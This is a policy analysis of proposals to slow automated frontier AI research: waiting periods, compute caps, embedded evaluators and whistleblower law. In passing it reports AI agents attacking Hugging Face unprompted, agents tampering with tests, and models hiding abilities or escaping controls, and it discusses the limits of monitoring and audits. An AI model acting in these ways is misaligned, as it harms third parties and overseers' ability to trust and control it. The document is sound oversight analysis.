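Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in two essays. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

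He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training continues. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then sets common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He notes that some useful agreements between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. An agreement among competitors to slow down can look like a cartel, which is one reason to put a waiting period into law.

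Amodei also argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn from existing models about controlling stronger ones. He accepts that the old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time, had force in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

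*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for federal law. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also cap the speed of AI-driven research so that it stops short of full recursive self-improvement, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. At the same time, Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (30 November 2026). Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time.

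Anthropic also delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says this freed staff for security work and helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is some evidence that a company can use the time well, though the figure doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

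### How much a waiting period slows the loop

If each model generation takes 120 days and AI research stops completely during the wait, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 134 days. Progress per day falls to 120/134 of its old rate, which is about 10% slower. A 60-day wait gives a 180-day cycle and slows progress by 33%, and a 90-day wait gives a 210-day cycle and slows it by 43%.

These figures are upper limits because people would continue doing research during the wait, using the previous model, which has already completed its own waiting period. If research with the older model runs at a fraction s of the speed it would reach with the new one, a wait of W days delays research by only (1 − s) × W days, and the cycle takes 120 + (1 − s) × W days.

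| Length of wait | Research stops | Older model gives 50% of the speed | Older model gives 80% of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% slower | 6% slower | 2% slower |
| 60 days | 33% slower | 20% slower | 9% slower |
| 90 days | 43% slower | 27% slower | 13% slower |

The last column is probably the most realistic. If AI help doubles the speed of research every year, and three generations of models come out each year, each model makes research about 1.26 times as fast as the one before. Research with the older model then runs at 79% of the pace it would with the newer one, so Anthropic's 14-day wait would set its research back about three days per generation. It would cause no delay if the company would have spent those two weeks testing the model anyway.

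Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. By the same arithmetic, even if research stopped during every wait, a 90-day rule would have to apply to 16 months' worth of ordinary progress to add one year. With the older model working at 80%, it would have to apply to nearly seven years' worth. A waiting period on this scale can't provide the time he wants without other limits.

The wait has a larger effect if the loop speeds up. With a 90-day wait, at most four models a year could each help build the next, however fast they work. With a 14-day wait, the limit is about 26. If automated research cut the cycle to 30 days, a 14-day wait could slow the loop by up to 32%. A fixed wait therefore suits Amodei's stated aim of stopping the process "accelerating out of control" better than it suits slowing research at its present speed.

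A developer could still weaken the rule by choosing what counts as a new model. A company that improves one model continuously might say the model is never finished, or might let an unfinished version do research while training continues. The waiting period should therefore apply to each saved version that is clearly more capable than the last.

The waiting period could also extend past a model's public release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff first had it. If the company had put the model on general sale then, rivals could have used it for AI research while a 90-day rule on developers' own research still barred Anthropic's staff from doing so. Amodei's proposal avoids this in principle because it would bar the use of a new model to improve any future frontier model, but enforcing it would require checking what customers do with the new model.

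### What counts as AI research

Every version of these rules has to distinguish AI research from other work, which is hard to do for ordinary programming. Designing a new training algorithm is clearly AI research and fixing the company's payroll page clearly isn't, but much of the work falls in between. For example, an engineer might ask a model to repair a data-loading library that the company uses both to serve customers and to train its next model.

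A ban based on the purpose of the work would be nearly impossible to check, since a company could describe a repair as customer service. Restricting a new model's access is easier. During the waiting period, the company could deny the model access to training code, experimental results and the clusters that run experiments. An examiner could then compare the access logs with the list of restricted systems. These restrictions would also block some harmless work and give companies a reason to move useful code out of the restricted systems.

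Even if access controls keep a new model out of AI research entirely, the model can still speed up research by doing other work and freeing people for it. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, 60 in AI research and 40 in ordinary programming. If the model takes over half of the ordinary programming, 20 people can move, and research staff rises from 60 to 80. With the weights in Tadepalli's model, research would go about 17% faster, although the new model had done none of it. Preventing this would require barring all internal use except testing. That rule is simple to state, but it would also stop the company from using the model for the security and safety work that the waiting period is meant to allow time for. An exception for safety research would again require defining which purposes are allowed, which is difficult because better methods for controlling a model often also make it more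 useful.

Some proposals set a threshold for overall automation instead of classifying tasks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that companies' voluntary policies already treated automated AI research as a capability to watch for, alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's threshold, progress at twice the earlier rate, measures results, so no one can confirm that the company has crossed it until the acceleration is under way. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* would apply its safeguards once agents "significantly automate or accelerate" AI development. This threshold could catch the change sooner, but a regulator could not enforce it without a numerical definition of "significantly."

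SAFE's requirement for meaningful human oversight has the same gap. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear. A person who approves 45 code changes a day oversees them only formally. A regulator could set a minimum review time or test reviewers by planting faults for them to find. Either measure is easier to verify than a general promise of control.

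### Limits on growth and on research compute

A limit on capability growth would address acceleration directly, but it requires an agreed measure. If the law capped growth at 1.5 times the earlier rate, Anthropic would be in breach under METR's main estimate but safely within the limit under some other reasonable analyses. A company facing large penalties would challenge the choice of method in court, and the court might well agree that the estimate is too uncertain to justify a penalty.

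OpenAI's federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in existing systems. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, replied that neither metrics for recursive self-improvement nor the evaluation methods the blueprint relies on exist yet. A more modest bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would pay for some of the missing work. As the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it, the bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop later models on their own. This would give the government more information without slowing any developer.

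Limits on inputs are easier to check, and SB 27's cap on research compute is the clearest example. The cap doesn't restrict who may buy chips, and it could slow progress more than a waiting period would. In Tadepalli's model, halving research compute while labour stays the same slows software progress by about 27%, roughly double the 13% from a 90-day wait in the more realistic case above. If agents supply most of the labour and run on the same capped chips, the slowdown could approach 50%.

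A proportional cap has a weakness, since the amount of research compute it allows grows with the company. At a cap of 30%, a developer with 100 units of compute may use 30 for research. If it doubles its capacity to serve more customers, it may use 60. According to Mowshowitz, the pseudonymous commentator Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about fractional caps. The cap also needs a definition of research compute, although disputes over that definition would be about metered computing jobs rather than people's intentions.

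### Capture, open models, foreign rivals and delay

Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect its own position. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, wrote that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Mowshowitz replies that the meaningful restrictions in the California bills apply only to frontier laboratories, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage to everyone else.

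That is a good answer to the claim that a waiting period would shut out small competitors. But companies can also capture regulation by influencing who enforces it, and Anthropic's leaked draft looks worse on that point. It would let evaluators certify themselves and never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Hashim sees the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from an executive branch that has already targeted it. A regulator can accept Anthropic's case for waiting without accepting its view of who should decide.

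Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into the scheme. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can enforce a 90-day wait before they are used for research. A strict rule would therefore have to delay publication too, and independent researchers would lose access for that time. The burden on small companies that adapt open models depends on how the law measures compute and which developers it covers. The FRONTIER Act's July text includes the original training run in a modified model's compute, so a small firm's adapted version could count as a frontier model. But the Act would require only developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI to publish a framework. That would exempt nearly all small firms, but also a well-funded newcomer with little revenue, even if it had a very capable model.

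The strongest practical objection is that foreign rivals would not have to wait. If research stopped during each wait, a leading American developer would lose about 156 days of progress over a year under a 90-day rule. If the older model kept working at 80%, the loss would be about 48 days. A developer six months ahead could lose 48 days a year and stay ahead for several years, but losing 156 days would use up most of its lead in the first year. Under a 14-day rule, it would lose between 8 and 38 days a year.

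Amodei takes this objection seriously, since he opposes letting authoritarian states build advanced AI first. He would keep export controls on chips while the United States seeks an agreement with China, so the success of a pacing law would depend partly on the controls it was meant to supplement. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* also proposes an international deal, which would link trade to pacing. Such a deal would have to address verification, because a secret breach of a waiting period is much harder to detect than a new data centre. Until a deal is in place, a short American waiting period is easier to defend than a long one.

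The rules may also take effect too late. Most of SAFE's provisions would start 18 months after enactment, or more than four generations at 120 days each. If Congress had passed the draft the week its sponsors published it, those provisions would have started in June 2028. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately, but it is meant for immediate danger and would do little about a steady rise in the pace of research. Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away, and he supports SB 27 partly because he no longer expects a federal bill to arrive in time.

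Some delay is defensible because the government has to hire evaluators and work out how to test for things it cannot yet measure. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that if Congress overrides state laws first and builds the replacement later, neither level of government will have working rules in the meantime. SAFE avoids this gap by leaving stronger state laws in force, while Anthropic's draft would risk creating one. Congress could also bring the parts of a bill into force at different times. A waiting period needs much less preparation than approval by test, because an inspector only has to establish when the developer finished a model and when that model first gained access to research systems.

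## Outside evaluators and auditors inside the laboratories

Verifying even a simple waiting period requires someone who can read a company's access logs and has no stake in what they show. Reports on internal use also need independent verification, since a regulator otherwise learns only what the developer chose to write. An outside evaluator can check those reports against the company's records. The check's usefulness depends on who appoints and pays the evaluator, which systems and staff the evaluator can reach, what the evaluator may publish, and who can act on a bad finding.

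### How an outside check produces evidence

The developer in the specimen entry reported that its staff checked 57,600 changes to its training code in one quarter. An evaluator who has only the filing can judge whether that figure is plausible. With access to the code-review system, the evaluator can draw 200 of those changes at random and see what the reviewers did. If 40 of them got less than a minute's attention, about 20% of all the reviews were probably nominal, give or take six percentage points. The draw has to be random, because a company that picks the 200 changes itself can choose the ones reviewed most carefully. Interviews can add information that isn't in the logs, such as whether reviewers feel free to reject an agent's work.

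Rare events are much harder to find. If agents tamper with a test in one session out of 10,000, a sample of 200 sessions will miss it 98% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing a single case, the evaluator would have to read about 30,000 sessions, which would take six people nearly five months at ten minutes per session. In practice an evaluator needs automated monitors to pick out suspicious sessions. If these are the company's own monitors, the evaluator will also miss any suspicious sessions they fail to flag.

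### Evaluators invited by the company

METR's work at Anthropic is the most developed case of a company inviting its own evaluators. It began when Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two Claude models posed very little risk of sabotage, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a February 2026 report, also drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

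In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started. It said it can't publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors or has commercial value, so evaluators will see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and that the company can still require some redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

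Five days later, METR published a review that shows what an evaluator can learn under weaker terms. It covered the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

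The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring, one of its main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The risk may not stay low, since the next model will be more capable.

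Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that the methods behind the low rating would have revealed a higher risk. Anthropic's own report lists several reasons for doubt: models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, recognise tests more often than it thinks, or misbehave only in contexts that testers never try. Their abilities might also change suddenly as they grow. Access to more documents wouldn't resolve these doubts, because the company doesn't have the answers either.

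METR's November work on research speed revealed another gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference matters because Anthropic's safety threshold for acceleration is two.

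Readers still could not check most of the evidence in that assessment because Anthropic redacted it. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This right stops a company from hiding that it redacted evidence, but readers must trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

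In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In her view, companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify, so outside investigators should produce new evidence instead of checking existing claims. Publication would also let other scientists judge the evaluators, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. Her argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards, because other companies could copy them to everyone's benefit, and weaker for details of how AI speeds up training, because these could help competitors go faster. A regulator could receive those details in confidence, but someone other than the developer would have to decide which details qualify.

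### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to four layers of control over frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
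2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The first layer covers training as well as release, so an auditor could in principle look at research agents. But the accord imposes no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Under a later deadline, the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors. A narrow audit by a friendly firm would satisfy the accord, because each company chooses its own auditor and the findings go to its board.

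Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows that laws or regulations may eventually follow.

### Assessors licensed by government

Under licensing, private organisations still do the checking, but the government decides which ones qualify. The MONITOR Act relies on private organisations for tests before release, and the FRONTIER Act's July text relies on them for yearly audits.

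Under OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law, large developers would hire an independent auditor every year. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would evaluate the most capable models before public release and certify private assessors to carry out periodic technical reviews. The first priorities for these reviews would include progress towards recursive self-improvement and highly capable models in internal use, which release testing can miss. CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

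The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this check is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. The certified assessors do not exist yet. The institute suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry.

Its more basic objection is that the annual audit only tests whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass easily. The audit doesn't test whether the developer's public report is complete or its redactions are fair. The institute proposes that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions. A recent complaint about Anthropic shows why the choice of framework matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*,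 relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the company created a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. An auditor who checked compliance with that document alone would find no binding rules on internal deployment.

California took its first steps toward licensing evaluators in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for their field.

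### Government staff and evaluators chosen by the state

The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, so companies could not choose who checks them. The evaluators' findings would matter only if the administration acted on them.

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, takes a similar approach at state level. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026, and it had not received a vote by the next day. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to "large frontier developers", those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were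 at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to make a company disclose information about it.

AB 1 would fix two weaknesses in SB 53, California's existing law. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether SB 53 required anyone to report incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. AB 1 would cover such incidents. According to Mowshowitz, it would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, so developers could no longer leave the speed of their research out of their assessments. The bill would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, also notes that it would extend the law to more companies and to model development. California's attorney general is a co-sponsor, and Mowshowitz expects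 a similar version to pass once its drafters fix some technical problems.

These orders, like the emergency power in SAFE, are poorly suited to gradual acceleration. If an AB 1 evaluator found that a company's agents had doubled the speed of its research without any accident, the state might need the limits in SB 27 to do much about it.

| Arrangement | Who checks | Who can act on a bad finding | Status in early December 2026 |
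|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR staff, at Anthropic's invitation | Anthropic; METR can publish its conclusions | Began in October |
| White House Accord | External auditor or evaluator | The company and its board | Signed 29 September, voluntary |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, private auditors and certified assessors | The developer decides on release | Proposal from June |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Outside auditor, once a year | The developer; Commerce for dangerous models | Introduced in July, since revised |
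| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Commerce, through the release licence | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff in the company | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| AB 1 | Embedded evaluators the state assigns | Office of Emergency Services, in an incident | Introduced 7 December |

### Dependence on the audited company

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

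Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out equity in the company and financial dependence on it, but they don't cover friendship. METR's record is better evidence of its independence. It criticised Anthropic's monitoring and risk report when the company could have vetoed the review, and in November it found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. But none of those findings stopped a product, and nobody knows how METR or Anthropic would behave if a finding threatened to delay a model worth billions of dollars.

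Gyges is right about revocable access, no matter how honest METR is. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor has legal powers that the bank cannot withdraw. AB 1 would come closer to that model, though it would not remove the social ties, because the state would have to recruit from the same small field.

### Too few people

Few people are qualified to inspect an AI laboratory, and the best of them are also people the laboratories want to hire. The credits of the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, illustrate this. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' safety reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

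Putting a team of six, the size of METR's, in each of five frontier companies would take 30 people, which a government could probably find. It is more doubtful that six per company would be enough. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running in August, or 5,000 for each evaluator on a team of six. OpenAI suggests that assessors use AI themselves, which seems unavoidable at this scale. But an evaluator who uses a company's own model to search its logs is relying on the system under examination. A model from another developer would be safer, though the company would then have to give a competitor's product access to its logs.

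EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would ease the shortage of experts, because less experienced staff could run them. They work best for clear-cut questions, such as whether a model had access to a training cluster on a given day. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities still takes experts.

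### Evaluators as a leak risk

A competitor or a foreign government could steal a laboratory's methods from an outside evaluator who can see them. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

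Keeping the work on company equipment, as Anthropic does, reduces this danger because the most sensitive files need never reach the evaluator's own systems. Giving six more people access also adds little to the risk from a company's existing staff. The risk grows if one organisation works inside several laboratories, because one disloyal employee or successful intrusion could then expose all their secrets. A regulator could require a separate team for each company and a waiting period before any evaluator joins a competitor. But separate teams would make it harder to compare companies, and a longer waiting period would make the job less attractive to people who are already in short supply.

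## Employees and whistleblowers as a source of enforcement

The engineers who start a developer's 30,000 agents and review their code already know much of what a regulator would want to find out, and six evaluators cannot watch that many agents. Rules on internal use depend on such people more than most regulation does. When a factory pollutes a river, someone downstream can test the water. If a developer lets a new model rewrite its training code on the third day of a 14-day wait, it sells no product and ships no chip, and the only record is a log on its own servers. Senator Coons (2025), a sponsor of the federal whistleblower bill, has complained that technology companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators or independent researchers do.

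### One disclosure under California law

Suppose an engineer at a large California developer sees in the access logs that a new model accessed the training code during the company's waiting period. The breach has hurt nobody, and she wants to tell someone who can act on it.

California's SB 53, which requires developers to report on internal use, also protects whistleblowers on their staff. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law, and that a large developer violates SB 53 if it breaks its own published safety framework. An engineer who reports a breach of the waiting period is therefore protected if the framework includes it, but probably not if the company announced it only in an essay, unless the company also made materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. This matters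 at Anthropic, whose critics complain that its compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

An employee could report a danger that breaks no law, but only as a "covered employee". *California SB 53* (2025) limits that group to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks a court could read this to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. An engineer whose job is to make training faster may not be covered under either reading.

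A covered employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the law's threshold of a single incident with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The model must cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. Faster research isn't on that list, so the engineer would have to argue that it makes one of those outcomes likely.

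A covered employee can take such a concern to a manager, a colleague with authority to investigate, the state Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process. They must give the person who reported monthly updates and share reports with the company's directors every quarter, except with any director whom a report accuses. LawAI notes that the company may still guess who wrote a report, especially if few people can use the process, and that the law does not stop it from trying. An employee acting in good faith can use the internal process, but without reasonable cause is not protected from retaliation.

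If the company then demotes her, she has to show that her report was a contributing factor. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have demoted her anyway. A court can order the company to restore her position while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. The state's penalty for retaliation is much weaker than these protections, at no more than $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of $500 million, the minimum annual revenue for a large developer.

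If an employee reports a breach of her company's framework, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. If she reports a danger that breaks no law, LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene and no clear power for the Office of Emergency Services to make the company change course. The public may learn little in either case. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that the reports are exempt from public records requests, though the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary from 1 January 2027.

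### The federal bill

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, any member of Congress or a responsible person inside the company. Unlike SB 53's rule on dangers, the bill has no 50-victim threshold, so the engineer would have a better chance of protection.

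A worker who suffers retaliation would file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court if the Secretary did not issue a decision within 180 days. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. The company could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the case into private arbitration. But if a model generation takes 120 days, 180 days is one and a half generations, so the worker could be reinstated long after the research she objected to had produced the next model.

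LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated on 5 June 2026, lists no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. On 20 August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) wrote in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also noted similar provisions in a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. Like the other federal proposals, the original bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

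Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a broader bill that three House members introduced on 9 October. It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. It would protect an AI researcher who discloses a danger that no law forbids only if "wrongdoing" includes such dangers.

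### Europe's reporting channel

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's provider, including contractors, shareholders and managers, can use it (Pingen, 2025, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A secure inbox lets officials ask an anonymous source follow-up questions (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). This is valuable for technical reports because a first message rarely contains everything an investigator needs.

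The European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act at first came without legal protection. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that people who broke a non-disclosure agreement to use the tool were not protected from retaliation. On 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover breaches of the AI Act. The directive reverses the burden of proof, so a worker who reported a breach and then suffered harm does not have to prove that the report caused it. It also protects the worker's relatives and colleagues, and in some cases people who go to the press, for instance when they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger.

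The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on the same day. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A tip that a company's research agents have escaped its controls could therefore lead to an inspection of the model, which California's process does not guarantee.

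Geography limits the directive's protection. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the example of an employee who reports weak cybersecurity around a high-risk model, but adds that the directive applies only if EU law governs the working relationship. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office the same logs as a colleague in Paris and have no protection under the directive if her employer found out.

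### Taking the evidence out

The access logs are the engineer's best evidence and very likely her employer's trade secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses them in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants. A company that omits notice of it from a worker's confidentiality agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues that worker under the Act.

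The immunity covers a confidential report to an official but not a post on the internet, which answers much of the worry that whistleblowing will spread algorithmic secrets. But it only removes liability under trade-secret law. It doesn't stop the company from firing an employee who reports, and it doesn't excuse breaking into files she had no permission to open. It also doesn't clearly apply when the conduct she reports is dangerous but legal. In that case, she might have a right under SB 53 to warn the Attorney General but not know whether she may attach the logs.

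| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules | Trade-secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Not enacted | In force for AI since 2 August 2026 | In force since 2016 |
| Who has protection | Employees; fewer for lawful dangers | Employees and contractors, current or former | Most people who work with the company, under EU law | Employees, contractors and consultants |
| Lawful but dangerous conduct | Only catastrophic risk | Yes, if the response was inadequate | Only if it breaches or defeats the purpose of the rules | No |
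| Main remedy | Court orders, damages, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Reversed burden of proof; national remedies | Immunity from trade-secret claims |

### Who and what the laws miss

Contractors do much of the testing at frontier developers, but SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover them. The federal bill covers contractors but probably not outside evaluators. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, note that these evaluators often work under unpaid partnerships, while the bill defines an employer as someone who pays. An evaluator who disclosed that a laboratory had reported only its favourable test results might have no protection against losing access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

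For acceleration, the largest gap in whistleblower protection is lawful but dangerous conduct, since no American law yet limits how fast a company may automate its research. The federal bill comes closest to filling this gap, but its phrase "failure to appropriately respond" would require a worker to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could point to almost any meeting or memo as a response. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase. New York already protects reports of dangers to public health or safety even when the danger is not catastrophic, so a worker may be safer giving the same warning there than in California.

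A non-disparagement agreement can also silence a worker even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because she may not know that or may not be able to afford a court case to find out. The federal bill would help her once the company tried to enforce the agreement. Under American securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can step in earlier. Rule 21F-17 lets it punish a company for using an agreement that impedes reports to the agency, even if the agreement never silenced anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in its 2024 financial year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. They want the same rule for AI.

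Share grants also give a company leverage over its staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose one of these engineers loses her job with three years of equal share grants still to come, and wins her case after a year without work. She loses $240,000 to $312,000 in salary and $735,000 to $952,000 in shares. If the court awards nothing for the shares and the company does not rehire her, double back pay covers about 40% to 60% of her loss. A rise in the share price would widen the gap. The bill might already cover equity through damages, but adding a sentence that says so would remove the doubt.

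Many researchers also depend on their jobs for their visas, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. The federal bill does not address immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose letting whistleblowers stay and work for up to two years while a complaint is pending.

Classified work is harder to cover under any of these schemes. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The federal bill protects only "lawful" disclosures, so an employee could not safely give classified details to an official who lacks clearance. The EU directive leaves classified information to other rules, and even Gitau and colleagues would not protect its public release. If a government moved a laboratory's most advanced research into a classified programme, the staff who understood it best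 could report concerns to fewer people.

### What insiders have disclosed so far

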